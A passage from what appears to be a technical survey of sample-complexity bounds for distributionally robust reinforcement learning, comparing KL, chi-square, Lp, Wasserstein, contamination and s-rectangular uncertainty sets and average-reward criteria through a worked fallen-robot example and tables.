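With γ = 0.99 and p_min = 0.001, the first bound is 10²² times the benchmark and the variance-reduced bound is 10¹¹ times. Wang, Zou and Wang (2024), in *Model-Free Robust Reinforcement Learning with Sample Complexity Analysis*, used multilevel Monte Carlo, which combines batches of different sizes so that their systematic errors largely cancel. Wang, Deng and colleagues list this method's sample requirement as SA/(p_min(1−γ)⁵ε²), or 10⁷ times the benchmark. That would be far fewer samples than the variance-reduced algorithm needs, but Wang, Zou and Wang expected to improve on that algorithm only after adding variance reduction to their own, so the listed formula may omit a factor.

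These results are all upper bounds, so they do not prove that model-free learning needs more samples under KL uncertainty. In the ordinary problem, variance-reduced Q-learning matches the benchmark. Wang, Deng and colleagues expect that their analysis of the counting method could improve the model-free bounds.

### The 2026 upper bound

For radii up to 1, Wang, Deng and colleagues proved that the plug-in algorithm DRVI succeeds with

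SA / ((1−γ)³ε²) × [ min{e^(2σ/p_min), 1 + 2√σ/p_min, 2/p_min} + √σ/(1−γ) ]

samples, up to constants and logarithms. For radii from 1 to log(1/p_min), the expression in square brackets becomes 1/p_min + e^σ/(1−γ).

The worst row can make a next state up to 1/p_min times as likely as it is in the simulator, so the data may contain very few visits to the states that matter most. For σ above 1, the variance that determines the one-step error is at most

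(2/p_min) × (variance of the next state's value under the worst row) + 8e^σ × span².

The variance argument from the ordinary problem also applies to the first part, so this part still grows with the cube of the horizon and is 1/p_min times the benchmark. The second part depends on the span, which can be as large as 1/(1−γ) at every step, so it grows with the fourth power of the horizon.

For very small radii, the worst row hardly differs from the nominal one. If σ is no larger than either (1−γ)² or p_min, the expression in brackets is bounded by a constant, and the robust problem needs no more samples than the ordinary one. No earlier KL bound showed this.

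The formula above omits a term of order 1/(p_min(1−γ)²ε) draws per state–action pair, which appears in the full theorem for radii up to 1. This term is no larger than the benchmark if ε is at most p_min/(1−γ), which is 0.1 when γ = 0.99 and p_min = 0.001.

### Two kinds of hard problem

For radii from 1−γ up to log(1/p_min), Wang, Deng and colleagues proved a lower bound of

SA / ((1−γ)³ε²) × max{1, σe^σ/(1−γ), σ²(1−γ)/p_min},

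again up to logarithms. For radii below 1−γ, they rely on Shi and Chi's result that the requirement is at least the nominal benchmark.

The entry with e^σ comes from a problem like the fallen robot trying to get up. The better action fails with nominal probability γe^(−σ/γ). For γ = 0.99, this is 36 per cent at σ = 1, where no transition is rare, and about 5 per cent at σ = 3. In the worst case, the action fails more than 99 per cent of the time. As with chi-square sets, the learner has to infer a very small worst-case chance of success from attempts that often succeed in the simulator.

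Rare transitions cause the difficulty in the other construction. The robot makes a single attempt, which leads either to permanent safety or, with a probability of about p_min, to a permanent wreck. Leaving out logarithms, the worst-case chance of a wreck is of order σ, and a small error in p_min changes it by about σ/p_min times that error. After N draws, the sampling error is about √(p_min/N), so the worst-case chance is off by σ/√(p_min N) and the value by σ/((1−γ)√(p_min N)). Setting this equal to ε gives

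N = σ² / ((1−γ)²p_min ε²),

which is the last entry in the maximum multiplied by the benchmark for one pair. At σ = 1, it is the largest entry only if p_min is below about (1−γ)²/e. With γ = 0.99 and p_min = 0.00001, for example, it equals 1,000, compared with 270 for the entry with e^σ.

### One simulator at different radii

The table applies the formulas to γ = 0.99 and p_min = 0.001. It uses ε = 0.01 because the lower bound holds only for small errors, up to about 0.02 at σ = 1. The second column shows the highest probability that the set allows for a fall whose nominal probability is 0.001.

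| Radius σ | Worst-case chance of a fall | Price, lower bound | Price, upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.15% | 1 | 2 |
| 0.01 | 0.8% | 1 | 210 |
| 0.1 | 3.7% | 11 | 670 |
| 1 | 22% | 270 | 1,300 |
| 5 | 80% | 15,000 | 16,000 |
| 7 | 100% | 0.0000001 | 0.0000001 |

At σ = 5, the lower bound in the table omits the factor σ because the full theorem also divides by 1+σ. The bounds agree for radii up to (1−γ)², which is 0.0001, and for radii of at least 1 + log((1−γ)/p_min), which is about 3.3. They are furthest apart near σ = 1−γ. The bounds leave less uncertainty for simulators without such rare transitions. If p_min is at least 1−γ, they differ by at most about √(1/(1−γ)), which is 10 here.

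For rarer transitions, the bounds are further apart than the paper's introduction states. The introduction puts the largest gap at the greater of 1/(1−γ) and (1−γ)/p_min, but the theorems leave a gap of about √(1−γ)/p_min near σ = 1−γ. This gap is larger than both when p_min is below (1−γ)^1.5, which is 0.001 in this example. With p_min = 0.00001, the gap is about 10,000 instead of the stated 1,000.

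The table omits logarithms that reduce the lower bound by a factor of about 80 at σ = 1. The bound also has a constant factor of 1/8,457. The theorem therefore proves that the sample cost of robustness grows with the horizon, but not that it reaches 270 at γ = 0.99.

For the fallen robot, the number of draws can be calculated directly. As in the chi-square example, the simulated chances are set so that the worst-case chance of getting up is 0.010 for rolling and 0.005 for pushing. The ordinary learner needed about 300 draws of each action to bring the standard error down to the difference between the two chances. With a KL set, this takes about 2,400 draws of each action at radius σ = 1 and 63,000 at σ = 5, or about 8 and 210 times as many.

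### When the worst transition becomes certain

The sudden drop in the table's last row comes once σ reaches log(1/p_min), the KL divergence of a distribution that makes the rarest transition certain. For p_min = 0.001, this threshold is about 6.9, while the corresponding chi-square threshold, 1/p_min − 1, is 999.

Above this threshold, the adversary can force any transition that the nominal model allows, and the robust Bellman equation becomes

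V(s) = max over a of [ r(s,a) + γ min over possible s′ of V(s′) ].

The best policy is now the one with the highest total reward in its worst possible sequence of events. *Provably Efficient Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (Du, Wang and Huang, 2022) introduced this objective as worst-path reinforcement learning.

Deng, Khan and Zou (2025), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Iterated CVaR Reinforcement Learning with a Generative Model*, studied risk-sensitive learning, where each step counts only the worst fraction τ of outcomes. If τ is at most p_min, only the worst outcome counts, and they determined how many simulator samples this case requires. Their algorithm uses the lowest value among the next states that occurred at least once, regardless of how often each occurred. Once the data include the worst next state for every state-action pair, each update is exact. The number of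 samples needed, SA/p_min up to a logarithmic factor, therefore doesn't depend on ε or the horizon.

No method can succeed with substantially fewer samples. Wang, Deng and colleagues consider a choice between an action that always leads to safety and one that leads to a wreck with probability p_min. With p_min = 0.001, 250 draws of the risky action contain no wreck 78 per cent of the time, and the data on the two actions then look the same. Choosing the wrong action reduces value by 99 units at γ = 0.99.

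DRVI has a guarantee of this kind only when the radius is at least log(4/(3p_min)), about 7.2 in the example. It may underestimate the rarest probability by up to a quarter, and the set around the estimated row then needs a slightly larger radius to include a row in which the fall is certain. For radii between 6.9 and 7.2, a learner that knows the radius is above the threshold can use the worst-path algorithm instead.

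With 1,000 states and 10 actions, SA/p_min is ten million samples. Allowing for the logarithm, about 18,400 draws per pair, or 184 million in total, are enough to see every possible transition with probability 0.9. The ordinary problem needs ten billion samples at ε = 1 and a hundred trillion at ε = 0.01. Without logarithms, the price of robustness above the threshold is

(1−γ)³ε² / p_min,

which equals ε²/1,000 in this example. It is below one for every ε under about 32, although just below the threshold the price is around 100,000. At σ = 7, rolling and pushing both have a robust value of zero from the floor, because either can fail, and the learner needs to see each of them fail only once.

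## Other norms, other distances and uncertainty shared across actions

Chi-square and KL uncertainty sets can multiply the number of samples a learner needs, while total variation sets can increase it by at most constant and logarithmic factors. Because the three sets differ in several respects at once, comparing them does not show which difference determines how many samples robustness requires. Sets built from other distances, or with a budget shared across actions, help separate the effects of these differences.

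### Lp norms

The Lp norm of a change in the next-state probabilities is the p-th root of the sum of the absolute changes, each raised to the power p. The L1 norm is twice the total variation distance, the L2 norm is the straight-line distance, and the L∞ norm is the largest change in any one probability. Unlike the chi-square and KL divergences, these norms don't measure a change relative to the nominal probability.

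For sa-rectangular sets of this kind, Clavier, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Near-Optimal Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with General Lp Norms*, proved upper and lower bounds that match, for small ε and up to constants and logarithms, at

SA / ((1−γ)² max{1−γ, σ} ε²).

This is the total variation rate. The robot example shows why L2 behaves in the same way. The robot's next state is upright, crouching or fallen, with values 10, 6 and 0 and nominal probabilities 0.05, 0.75 and 0.2. In an L2 set of radius 0.05, the worst row moves 0.0328 of probability from upright and 0.0047 from crouching to fallen, which lowers the average value from 5 to 4.64. The shift would be the same if the nominal probabilities were 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2. An error in the estimated row therefore does not change the shift, unless the shift would push some probability below zero.

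Large Lp sets narrow the range of values, as large total variation sets do. An Lp set of radius σ contains the total variation set of radius σ/2, so the adversary can always move probability σ/2 to the worst state.

The theorem's proof requires a twice-differentiable norm, which means p of at least 2, and handles total variation separately. The dual formula for total variation clips all values at a single level, but with other norms the level varies between next states and depends on the nominal row, and this dependence adds a term to the upper bound. For L2 the extra term is at most of order S²A/((1−γ)²ε). With 1,000 states, 10 actions, γ = 0.99, σ = 0.1 and ε = 1, it comes to 100 billion samples, ten times the nominal benchmark, while the main term is only one billion. The extra term drops below the main one when ε is less than about 0.01, although Clavier and colleagues give a stricter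 threshold, 0.0001 here. The lower bound contains no such term, so the extra term may be an artifact of the proof.

For exponents between 1 and 2, *Towards Minimax Optimality of Model-based Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Clavier, Le Pennec and Geist, 2023) gives an earlier upper bound. It equals the nominal benchmark for radii below about (1−γ)/2 and is 1/(1−γ) times as large for larger radii.

The same radius can give very different amounts of protection under different norms. Suppose the nominal row spreads its probability evenly over 1,000 next states. An L2 set of radius 0.1 then includes a row with all the probability spread evenly over the worst 100. Getting from the nominal row to that one requires moving 90 per cent of the probability, while a total variation set of radius 0.1 allows only 10 per cent to be moved.

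### One budget for several actions

In all these sets, every state–action pair has its own budget. An s-rectangular set lets the adversary choose the rows for all actions in a state together, so the actions can share a budget. The usual version caps the sum of the A distances at Aσ. The average distance is then at most σ, but the adversary may use the whole Aσ on one action.

The best policy may now have to randomise. Suppose a fallen robot can try to get up by rolling or pushing, each succeeds with nominal probability 0.3, and the two actions share a total variation budget of 0.2. The adversary knows the policy but not the outcome of any coin toss. If the robot always rolls, the adversary uses the whole budget on rolling and reduces the robot's chance of getting up to 0.1. If the robot chooses by tossing a fair coin, it uses each action only half the time, so its chance of getting up is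 0.2 however the adversary divides the budget. Randomising would not help if each action had a separate budget of 0.1.

*An Efficient Solution to s-Rectangular Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Kumar, Levy and colleagues, 2023) derives the best policy for Lp sets of small radius. The adversary can reduce a policy's value by an amount proportional to a norm of the policy's action probabilities, which is largest when the policy always takes the same action. The best policy never takes an action whose nominal value is below a threshold. It takes each of the other actions with probability proportional to the (p−1)th power of the difference between the action's nominal value and the threshold.

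For example, suppose that rolling is worth 10 and pushing 9 under the nominal model, and that a robot committed to one action can lose up to 2.24. With an L2 budget the threshold is 8. Rolling exceeds it by 2 and pushing by 1, so the robot should roll two-thirds of the time. This guarantees a value of 8, compared with 7.76 for always rolling and 7.92 for choosing between the two with a fair coin. With an L1 budget, the robot would choose with equal probability among all actions above the threshold, and with an L∞ budget it would always take the action with the highest nominal value.

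In *Near-Optimal Sample Complexities of Divergence-based S-rectangular Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Wang and Si motivate shared uncertainty with a shop that orders stock. Demand should not depend on the size of the order, but an sa-rectangular adversary can choose low demand after a large order and high demand after a small one. An s-rectangular set can exclude this by requiring the same demand distribution for every order. The sets in their theorems do not exclude it, because they limit only the total divergence across actions. If that limit is Aσ, the set contains the sa-rectangular set of radius σ, so its adversary is at least as strong.

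### Whether sharing a budget costs samples

The S²A² bounds of Yang and colleagues for total variation and KL suggested that learning requires more samples when uncertainty is shared across actions, but their extra factor of A came from using a grid over all randomised policies.

For total variation and for p of at least 2, the surplus came only from the proof. Clavier and colleagues proved an s-rectangular upper bound that is no larger than the sa-rectangular one at the same σ, with the same condition on ε for the smooth norms. The bound is smaller when both the best policy and the learned policy are deterministic, because the adversary can concentrate the whole budget on the one action in use, which narrows the range of values further. In that case, σA^(1/p) replaces σ in the bound. With 10 actions, an L2 budget and σ = 1−γ = 0.01, the relative sample requirement falls from 1 to about 0.3.

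Their lower bound for s-rectangular sets covers only the L∞ norm, so it does not show the effect of sharing an uncertainty budget across actions. Under this norm, the largest change over all rows is at most σ exactly when the largest change in each row is at most σ. Each action therefore has its own budget, and the set is sa-rectangular.

The KL bound of Li, Wang and Si, SA/(p_min(1−γ)⁴ε²), also holds for a family of divergences that includes chi-square. In the KL example with p_min = 0.001 and σ = 1, this bound is 100,000 times the nominal benchmark, while the earlier s-rectangular bound was 10¹² times the benchmark with 10 actions. For a failure probability of 0.1, the full theorem requires about 6,400 times as many samples as the simplified formula.

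They avoid the grid over policies by bounding the error for every policy at once. With N draws, the estimate of a transition probability q has a relative error of about 1/√(Nq), which is largest for the rarest transition. For any policy, the error in one update is at most about nine times the product of this largest relative error and the largest value, up to a logarithmic factor. Summed over the effective horizon, the error is of order 1/((1−γ)²√(N p_min)), and setting this equal to ε gives the formula.

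This bound has the best possible dependence on S, A and ε, but it does not show how sharing uncertainty across actions affects the number of samples needed. Even when each state has only one action, so that nothing is shared, the bound is 100,000 times the benchmark. For chi-square sets with σ = 1, the sa-rectangular requirement is only about 100 times the benchmark, so nearly all of the excess in the one-action case comes from looseness in the proof.

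Sharing the budget across actions cannot make the hardest KL and chi-square problems substantially easier either, at least if the number of actions may differ between states. Each decision can be split into two steps. The robot first chooses an action, which leads with certainty to a state reserved for that action. That state has a single action, which produces the uncertain outcome. KL and chi-square sets cannot alter the deterministic first step, and in the second step there is no other action to share the budget with. The s-rectangular problem is therefore as hard as the sa-rectangular one, apart from constants due to the extra steps. This argument is original, but the hard problem of Yang and colleagues already has the same layout. Whether a shared budget can make KL and chi-square problems harder remains open.

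Li, Wang and Si ran experiments on that layout with up to 1,000 states, and the error grew no faster than their theory predicts. But no two uncertain rows in that layout share a budget. Their inventory experiment, with 16 stock levels and up to five items per order, does involve sharing. The error there shrank in proportion to 1/√N for both KL and chi-square, as it does without sharing.

### Contamination sets

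In a contamination set, the next state follows the nominal row with probability 1−σ and is arbitrary with probability σ. The adversary always uses its share to send the process to the worst state, so the robust Bellman equation is

V(s) = max over a of [ r(s,a) + γ(1−σ) Σ P⁰(s′|s,a) V(s′) ] + γσ min V.

The last term is the same for every state and action, so it does not affect which action is best. The robust policy is the ordinary optimal policy for the smaller discount factor γ(1−σ). With γ = 0.99 and σ = 0.1, this factor is 0.891 and the effective horizon shrinks from 100 steps to about 9.

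The nominal benchmark can then supply an upper bound, as an original calculation shows. A loss in the shorter problem recurs each time the adversary sends the process back to the worst state, so the learner has to solve that problem about 11 times more accurately. In general, the loss allowed in the shorter problem is ε(1−γ)/(1−γ+γσ). Substituting this and the shorter horizon into the benchmark gives

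SA / ((1−γ)²(1−γ+γσ)ε²),

which is the total variation rate up to a constant. At σ = 0.1, the robust learner needs about a tenth of the ordinary number of samples.

*Improved Sample Complexity of Robust Reinforcement Learning with KL Uncertainty Sets* lists a published upper bound of SA/((1−γ)⁵ε²) for contamination sets, which is 10,000 times the benchmark at γ = 0.99. No matching lower bound seems to have been published.

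### Wasserstein sets

The Wasserstein distance takes into account how far apart the next states are. Moving probability 0.1 from one state to another produces a Wasserstein distance of 0.1 times the distance between the two states, so a small slip across the floor counts less than an equally likely jump to the far side of the room.

Xu, Panaganti and Kalathil (2023) gave the first sample bound for these sets in *Improved Sample Complexity Bounds for Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning*. They consider tasks of exactly H steps, with a different kernel at each step. The ordinary requirement for such tasks is SAH⁴/ε², and their bound is H(1+B/σ)² times as large, where B is the greatest distance between two states. With H = 100 and B = 1, this factor is about 12,000 at σ = 0.1 and 100 million at σ = 0.001. The factor grows without limit as σ shrinks and the robust problem approaches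 the ordinary one, so a large part of it must come from the proof.

The dual formula suggests a far lower price:

min over p of Σ p(s′) V(s′) = max over λ ≥ 0 of [ Σ p⁰(s′) V_λ(s′) − λσ ],

where V_λ(s′) is the smallest value of V(y) plus λ times the distance from s′ to y, over all states y. The penalty λσ contains no probabilities. If all states are at distance 1 from each other, the formula becomes the one for total variation, and that rate applies.

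For other distances, a rough calculation suggests that robust learning needs at most about as many samples as standard learning once σ/B exceeds √(1−γ), which is 0.1 at γ = 0.99, and at most about 1/(1−γ) times as many for smaller radii. The calculation relies on the adversary being able to send the process to the worst state with probability σ/B, and on V_λ varying no more widely than V. The sharper variance argument for total variation does not carry over directly, because two next states with equal values can lie at different distances from low-value states. No matching lower bound for general distances seems to have been published.

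### Sets whose worst case depends on the estimated kernel

The table sorts the uncertainty sets by how a small error in the estimated transition probabilities affects the worst case. The sample complexities are for sa-rectangular sets and omit constants and logarithmic factors.

| Uncertainty set | Effect of a small error in the estimated row | Price in the hardest problems |
|---|---|---|
| Total variation | Worst row moves by about as much | At most 1 |
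| Lp, p of at least 2 | The same, apart from a term that fades as ε shrinks | At most 1 for small ε |
| Wasserstein | The same, but for adjusted values | Unsettled |
| Contamination | Worst row moves by 1−σ times as much | At most 1 |
| Chi-square | Worst row can move much further | Can exceed 1 |
| KL | Worst row can move further still | Can exceed 1 |

For contamination sets, the adversary removes a fraction σ of every probability, so its shift depends on the estimated row. This dependence reduces errors, so it does not increase the number of samples needed.

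The sorting matches the known sample requirements, but the feature used to sort the sets may not be the cause. In the first four sets, the adversary can also send the process to its worst state from any state, even where the simulator never makes that transition. KL and chi-square sets do not allow this. A total variation set that rules out transitions the simulator never makes would separate the two features. Kumar and colleagues recommend this restriction as more realistic. The shift still does not depend on the estimated row, but if an upright robot never falls in the simulator, it never falls in the worst case either.

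Suppose γ = 0.99 and σ = 0.1, and rolling succeeds with nominal probability 0.110 and pushing with 0.105. In the worst case, these probabilities fall to 0.010 and 0.005, and the robust values from the floor are about 50 and 33. Reducing the standard error to the difference between the two probabilities takes about 3,900 draws of each action, compared with about 300 in an ordinary problem with success probabilities of 0.010 and 0.005. More generally, this report's own calculation shows that the sample requirement grows by a factor of order σ/(1−γ) for radii between 1−γ and one half, the same factor as in the chi-square lower bound. An uncertainty set can therefore raise the sample requirement without magnifying estimation errors. Total variation reduces the sample requirement only if the adversary can make transitions that never occur in the simulator.

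## Long-run average reward and the return of a surcharge

Discounting suits tasks with a natural time scale, but a warehouse robot may run for years, and its designer may care only about how many parcels it delivers per hour. The usual criterion for such tasks is the average reward per step over an unlimited time. Under this criterion, a total variation set can multiply the number of samples a learner needs, which never happens in the discounted theorem of Shi and colleagues. The difference comes mainly from which transitions the set allows to vary, not from the averaging.

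### Average reward, bias and span

The average reward ρ of a policy is the limit, as T grows, of its expected total reward over T steps divided by T. Suppose that at each step an upright robot earns 1 and falls with probability 0.01, while a fallen robot earns nothing and gets up with probability 0.04. In the long run the robot is upright four-fifths of the time, so ρ is 0.8 whether it starts upright or fallen.

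The starting state still affects the total reward. A robot that starts upright collects 20 more units on average than one that starts on the floor. The bias function h records these head starts. For the best policy it satisfies

ρ + h(s) = max over a of [ r(s,a) + Σ P⁰(s′|s,a) h(s′) ].

The equation still holds if the same constant is added to every entry of h, so only the differences between entries matter. The nominal span H₀ is the gap between the largest and smallest entries, which for this robot is 1/(0.01 + 0.04) = 20. If the equation has several solutions, H₀ is the smallest of their spans, and by convention it is never below 1. Replacing the sum with its minimum over the uncertainty set gives the best robust average reward ρ_σ and the robust span H_σ.

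Uncertainty can raise or lower the span. If a slippery floor can raise the robot's chance of falling by 0.01, the robust span is 16.7. If it can instead lower the chance of getting up by 0.01, the span is 25. If it can do both, the span is 20 again and the average reward drops to 0.6.

For the ordinary problem, Zurek and Chen (2023), in *Span-Based Optimal Sample Complexity for Average Reward MDPs*, established the benchmark

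SA H₀ / ε²,

which is minimax optimal up to logarithms. The span takes the place of the effective horizon. The error ε is now a loss per step, so ε = 0.01 corresponds to an error of about 1 in a discounted total with γ = 0.99. With 1,000 states, 10 actions, H₀ = 20 and ε = 0.01, the benchmark is two billion samples.

### Two rates and the threshold between them

*Robust Average-Reward Markov Decision Processes*, by Yuepeng Yang, Chen and Chi (August 2026), gives upper and lower bounds for total variation sets that match up to constants and logarithms. The bounds assume that every policy, under every kernel in the set, eventually settles into a single group of states, so that the average reward doesn't depend on the start. When ε is above about σH₀, the requirement is

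SA min{H₀, H_σ} / ε²,

and when ε is below about σH₀, it is

SA (min{H₀, H_σ} + σH_σ²) / ε².

Robustness lowers the optimal average reward by at most the threshold σH₀. An adversary that moves probability σ can lower the average bias of the next state by at most σH₀, so it can lower the long-run reward per step by at most the same amount. Some ordinary optimal policy therefore has a robust average reward within σH₀ of the nominal optimum, and no policy's robust average reward exceeds that optimum. The robot whose chances both worsen by 0.01 loses exactly the maximum, since its average reward falls by 0.2 and σH₀ = 0.01 × 20 = 0.2.

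If the tolerated error exceeds σH₀, the learner can ignore the uncertainty set and solve the nominal problem. When H_σ is smaller than H₀, solving the robust problem takes fewer samples than solving the nominal one. At this coarse accuracy, robust learning therefore needs at most as many samples as nominal learning, up to constants and logarithms.

When the target error is small, the ratio of robust to standard sample complexity is (min{H₀, H_σ} + σH_σ²)/H₀, which has no upper limit. Yang, Chen and Chi show that, for any fixed σ and any chosen pair of spans, there is a two-state problem with those spans, so H_σ can be any multiple of H₀.

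The constants in the two bounds leave a wide gap around the threshold. The upper bound drops the extra term only when ε is at least 7σH₀, and the lower bound includes it only when ε is at most σH₀/100. With H₀ = 20 and σ = 0.0001, these cutoffs are 0.014 and 0.00002. Between them, nobody has proved that the extra samples are necessary. For larger radii, the coarse case may not exist. With σ = 0.1 and H₀ above 10, for example, the threshold exceeds the largest possible average reward.

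### The same robot with and without a surcharge

The theorem allows each state–action pair its own radius, up to σ. For example, a fallen robot can try to get up by rolling or pushing, which work with nominal probabilities 0.110 and 0.105. Once upright, it falls with nominal probability 0.01. The radius for getting up is 0.1. In the first case below, the designer knows the chance of falling exactly, so the radius for falling is zero. In the second, the radius for falling is also 0.1. The figures are an original calculation from the published rate.

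| | Falls known exactly | Falls uncertain too |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-case chance of falling | 0.01 | 0.11 |
| Robust average reward, rolling | 0.50 | 0.083 |
| Robust average reward, pushing | 0.33 | 0.043 |
| Nominal span H₀ | 8.3 | 8.3 |
| Robust span H_σ | 50 | 8.3 |
| Extra term σH_σ² | 250 | 6.9 |
| Price at fine accuracy | 31 | 1.8 |

In the first case, the robust problem needs about 31 times as many samples as the nominal one. In the second case the ratio is 1.8, which is indistinguishable from 1 because the rate omits constants. The second robot's robust policy takes far fewer samples to learn, even though its adversary is more powerful.

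The quadratic term has the same origin as the surcharge for chi-square sets. In the first case, the worst-case chances of falling and of getting up are both of order 1/H_σ, and changing the chance of getting up by a small amount Δ changes the average reward by about H_σΔ/2. The learner therefore has to detect a difference of order ε/H_σ. But the simulated robot gets up with a probability slightly above σ, so each draw has a variance of about σ, and telling the actions apart takes about

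σ / (ε/H_σ)² = σH_σ² / ε²

draws. In an ordinary problem with the same span, the simulated chance itself would be of order 1/H, and the smaller variance would give H/ε².

The lower-bound proof uses a larger version of this problem, with at least five states and three actions. All the uncertainty is in one decision state, and every other radius is zero. With too few samples, any learner has at least a one-in-four chance of missing the target on one of two nearly identical models.

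### Equal radii

The two theorems conflict less than they seem to, because Shi and colleagues give every state–action pair the same radius σ, which limits the robust span H_σ. As in the discounted case, the adversary can send the process to the worst state with probability σ at every step. This keeps H_σ at or below 1/σ, so σH_σ² is at most H_σ. Lu, Chen and Si (2026) prove the same bound differently in *Distributionally Robust Average-Reward Reinforcement Learning* and give a two-state example that attains it.

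Ruling out a surcharge also requires showing that H_σ is not much larger than H₀. The robust bias h can be shifted so that its lowest entry is zero. One permitted kernel follows the nominal model with probability 1−σ and otherwise jumps to the state where h is lowest. Under that kernel, h is at most the value of a nominal problem with discount factor 1−σ and reward r − ρ_σ. The best such value is at most H₀ + (ρ₀−ρ_σ)/σ, where ρ₀ is the nominal optimum. The threshold argument bounds ρ₀−ρ_σ by σH₀, so H_σ is at most 2H₀.

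Together, the two limits keep min{H₀, H_σ} + σH_σ² below 3H₀, so with equal radii, averaging the reward adds no surcharge beyond constants and logarithms. This is an inference from the published bounds, and none of the papers states it. The bounds also imply a saving when H₀ is much larger than 1/σ. With H₀ = 1,000 and σ = 0.1, the expression is at most 20, or one-fiftieth of H₀. The discounted theorem gives a similar saving, with the effective horizon in place of H₀.

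Conversely, unequal radii can raise the sample requirement even with discounting. The discounted requirement already rose by a factor of order σ/(1−γ) when the total variation set excluded falls from the upright state because the simulator never produces them. Setting the radius to zero in the upright state has the same effect. Such sets are realistic because a designer may trust the simulated gearbox but doubt the simulated floor. Yang, Chen and Chi take the contrast with Shi and colleagues as evidence that how the set is specified affects the sample requirement.

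### Reduction to a discounted problem

Value iteration doesn't carry over directly, because without discounting a Bellman update need not shrink errors by a fixed factor. Yang, Chen and Chi instead solve a discounted problem around the observed frequencies, with a discount factor close to 1. If a policy is within e of the best robust discounted value, its robust average reward is within

(1−γ)(2H_σ + e)

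of the optimum. Setting 1−γ = ε/(3H_σ) and e = H_σ makes this equal to ε. With H_σ = 50 and ε = 0.01, the effective horizon is 15,000 steps, but the discounted value only has to be accurate to within 50.

Putting this horizon and accuracy into a general discounted bound gives SAH_σ/ε³, which is too large by a factor of about 1/ε when the extra term is small. Three refinements remove the excess:

- The discounted values have a span of at most 2H_σ, or 100 in the example, although they could in principle range up to 15,000.
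- When H₀ is the smaller span, the variance argument uses the nominal solution as a reference, which puts H₀ in the leading term in place of H_σ.
- General discounted proofs need at least about 1/(1−γ)² draws per pair, here 225 million. The new proof lowers this minimum to the order of 1/(1−γ), or 15,000, plus the draws that the final rate requires anyway.

If H₀ is below H_σ and ε is at least 7σH₀, the procedure solves the nominal discounted problem instead, with 1−γ = ε/(20H₀).

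These choices require both spans, which a learner rarely knows. A second procedure tries the discount factors 1/2, 3/4, 7/8 and so on, up to a limit set by the sample size, and computes a nominal and a robust candidate policy at each. It splits the data roughly in half so that the nominal candidates are tested on samples independent of those that produced them. It then computes a lower confidence bound on each candidate's robust average reward and returns the policy with the highest bound. One of the discount factors gives a horizon within a factor of two of the ideal, and one of its candidates has a bound within order ε of the optimum. The bounds hold for all candidates at once with high probability, so the returned policy's robust average reward is also within order ε of the optimum. The procedure needs as many samples as the first, up to constant and logarithmic factors.

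### Experiments on small problems

Yang, Chen and Chi tested the rates on problems with three or four states. For each setting they estimated N₉₅, the number of draws per pair at which the returned policy is ε-optimal with probability 0.95. They ran at least 1,000 trials at each sample size and 2,000 at sizes near N₉₅.

To test the coarse-accuracy case, they set ε = 0.02 and σ = 0.000025 and raised H₀ from 8 to 80. N₉₅ grew in proportion to H₀. To test the extra term, they kept H₀ near 5. N₉₅ grew with the square of H_σ as H_σ rose from 40 to 140 with σ fixed at 0.1, and in proportion to σ as σ rose from 0.02 to 0.22 with H_σ fixed at 50. At H_σ = 140 and σ = 0.1, the formula implies that robust learning needs nearly 400 times as many samples as non-robust learning.

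In each problem, one term dominates by design, which makes the slopes easy to read. The results confirm how the algorithm behaves on those problems, but they cannot rule out a better one.

A separate experiment tested the procedure that doesn't know the spans in nine settings, with σH₀/ε ranging from 0.2 to 2. It used ten times as many draws as the formula gives without its constants. As the ratio rose, the procedure switched from nominal to robust policies, and all 26,100 trials returned an ε-optimal policy. The lower bound for the extra term contains a factor as small as 1/256,000. The proved bounds are evidently much looser than the algorithm's performance, at least on easy problems like these. But the procedure depends on three numerical constants that the theory leaves open, and the researchers set them by convention.

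### Earlier bounds and other uncertainty sets

The first upper bounds grew with the square of a span or of a mixing time, the number of steps until a process's state barely depends on where it started. *A Reduction Framework for Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning under Average Reward* (Roch, Atia and Wang, 2025) also reduced the problem to a discounted one. Its total variation bound is SAH²/ε², where H is the largest span that one robust optimal policy has under any kernel in the set, even a favourable one. The learner must know H in advance. For the robot with uncertain falls, the set includes a floor on which the robot never falls and gets up with probability 0.01. That raises H to 100, while H_σ is 8.3. The old formula therefore gives 10,000/ε² draws per pair, and the new one gives about 15/ε².

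*Sample Complexity of Distributionally Robust Average-Reward Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Wang and Si, 2025) gave the first finite-sample guarantee for KL sets and a family that includes chi-square. The abstract gives the sample requirement as SAt²/ε², where t is the mixing time, but the bounds in the theorems also divide by p_min. With t = 50 and p_min = 0.001, the full bound is 50,000 times the nominal rate, SAt/ε². The radius can be at most p_min/8, or 0.000125 here, and often has to be smaller. Some limit of this kind is hard to avoid. For example, if a robot falls with probability 0.001 and gets up with probability 0.001, a KL set of radius 0.0011 contains a kernel in which it never falls or gets up, so the average reward depends on whether it starts upright or fallen.

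The model-free method in *Model-Free Robust Average-Reward Reinforcement Learning with Sample Complexity Analysis* (Roch, Atia and Wang, 2025) avoids both the mixing time and the need to know the span. It uses Halpern iteration, which averages each Bellman update with the starting point and so converges even when updates don't shrink errors. Estimating a worst case from n draws gives a systematic error of order 1/n, which would raise the requirement to SAH²/ε³. The method cancels most of this error by combining estimates from different sample sizes. For example, twice the estimate from 2n draws minus the estimate from n draws has no error of order 1/n. The resulting bound for KL and chi-square sets is SAH²/ε², except that the exponent of ε exceeds 2 by an amount that vanishes as ε shrinks. The KL formula contains neither p_min nor the radius, although both matter in the discounted problem.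 The proof assumes certain derivatives are bounded by constants, and these constants may depend on p_min and the radius.

In *Efficient Q-Learning and Actor–Critic Methods for Robust Average-Reward Reinforcement Learning*, Xu, Ganesh and Aggarwal (2026) instead construct a measure of error that every robust Bellman update shrinks, for contamination, total variation and Wasserstein sets. Roch and colleagues object that in this line of work the error can shrink arbitrarily slowly, which makes the bounds arbitrarily large.

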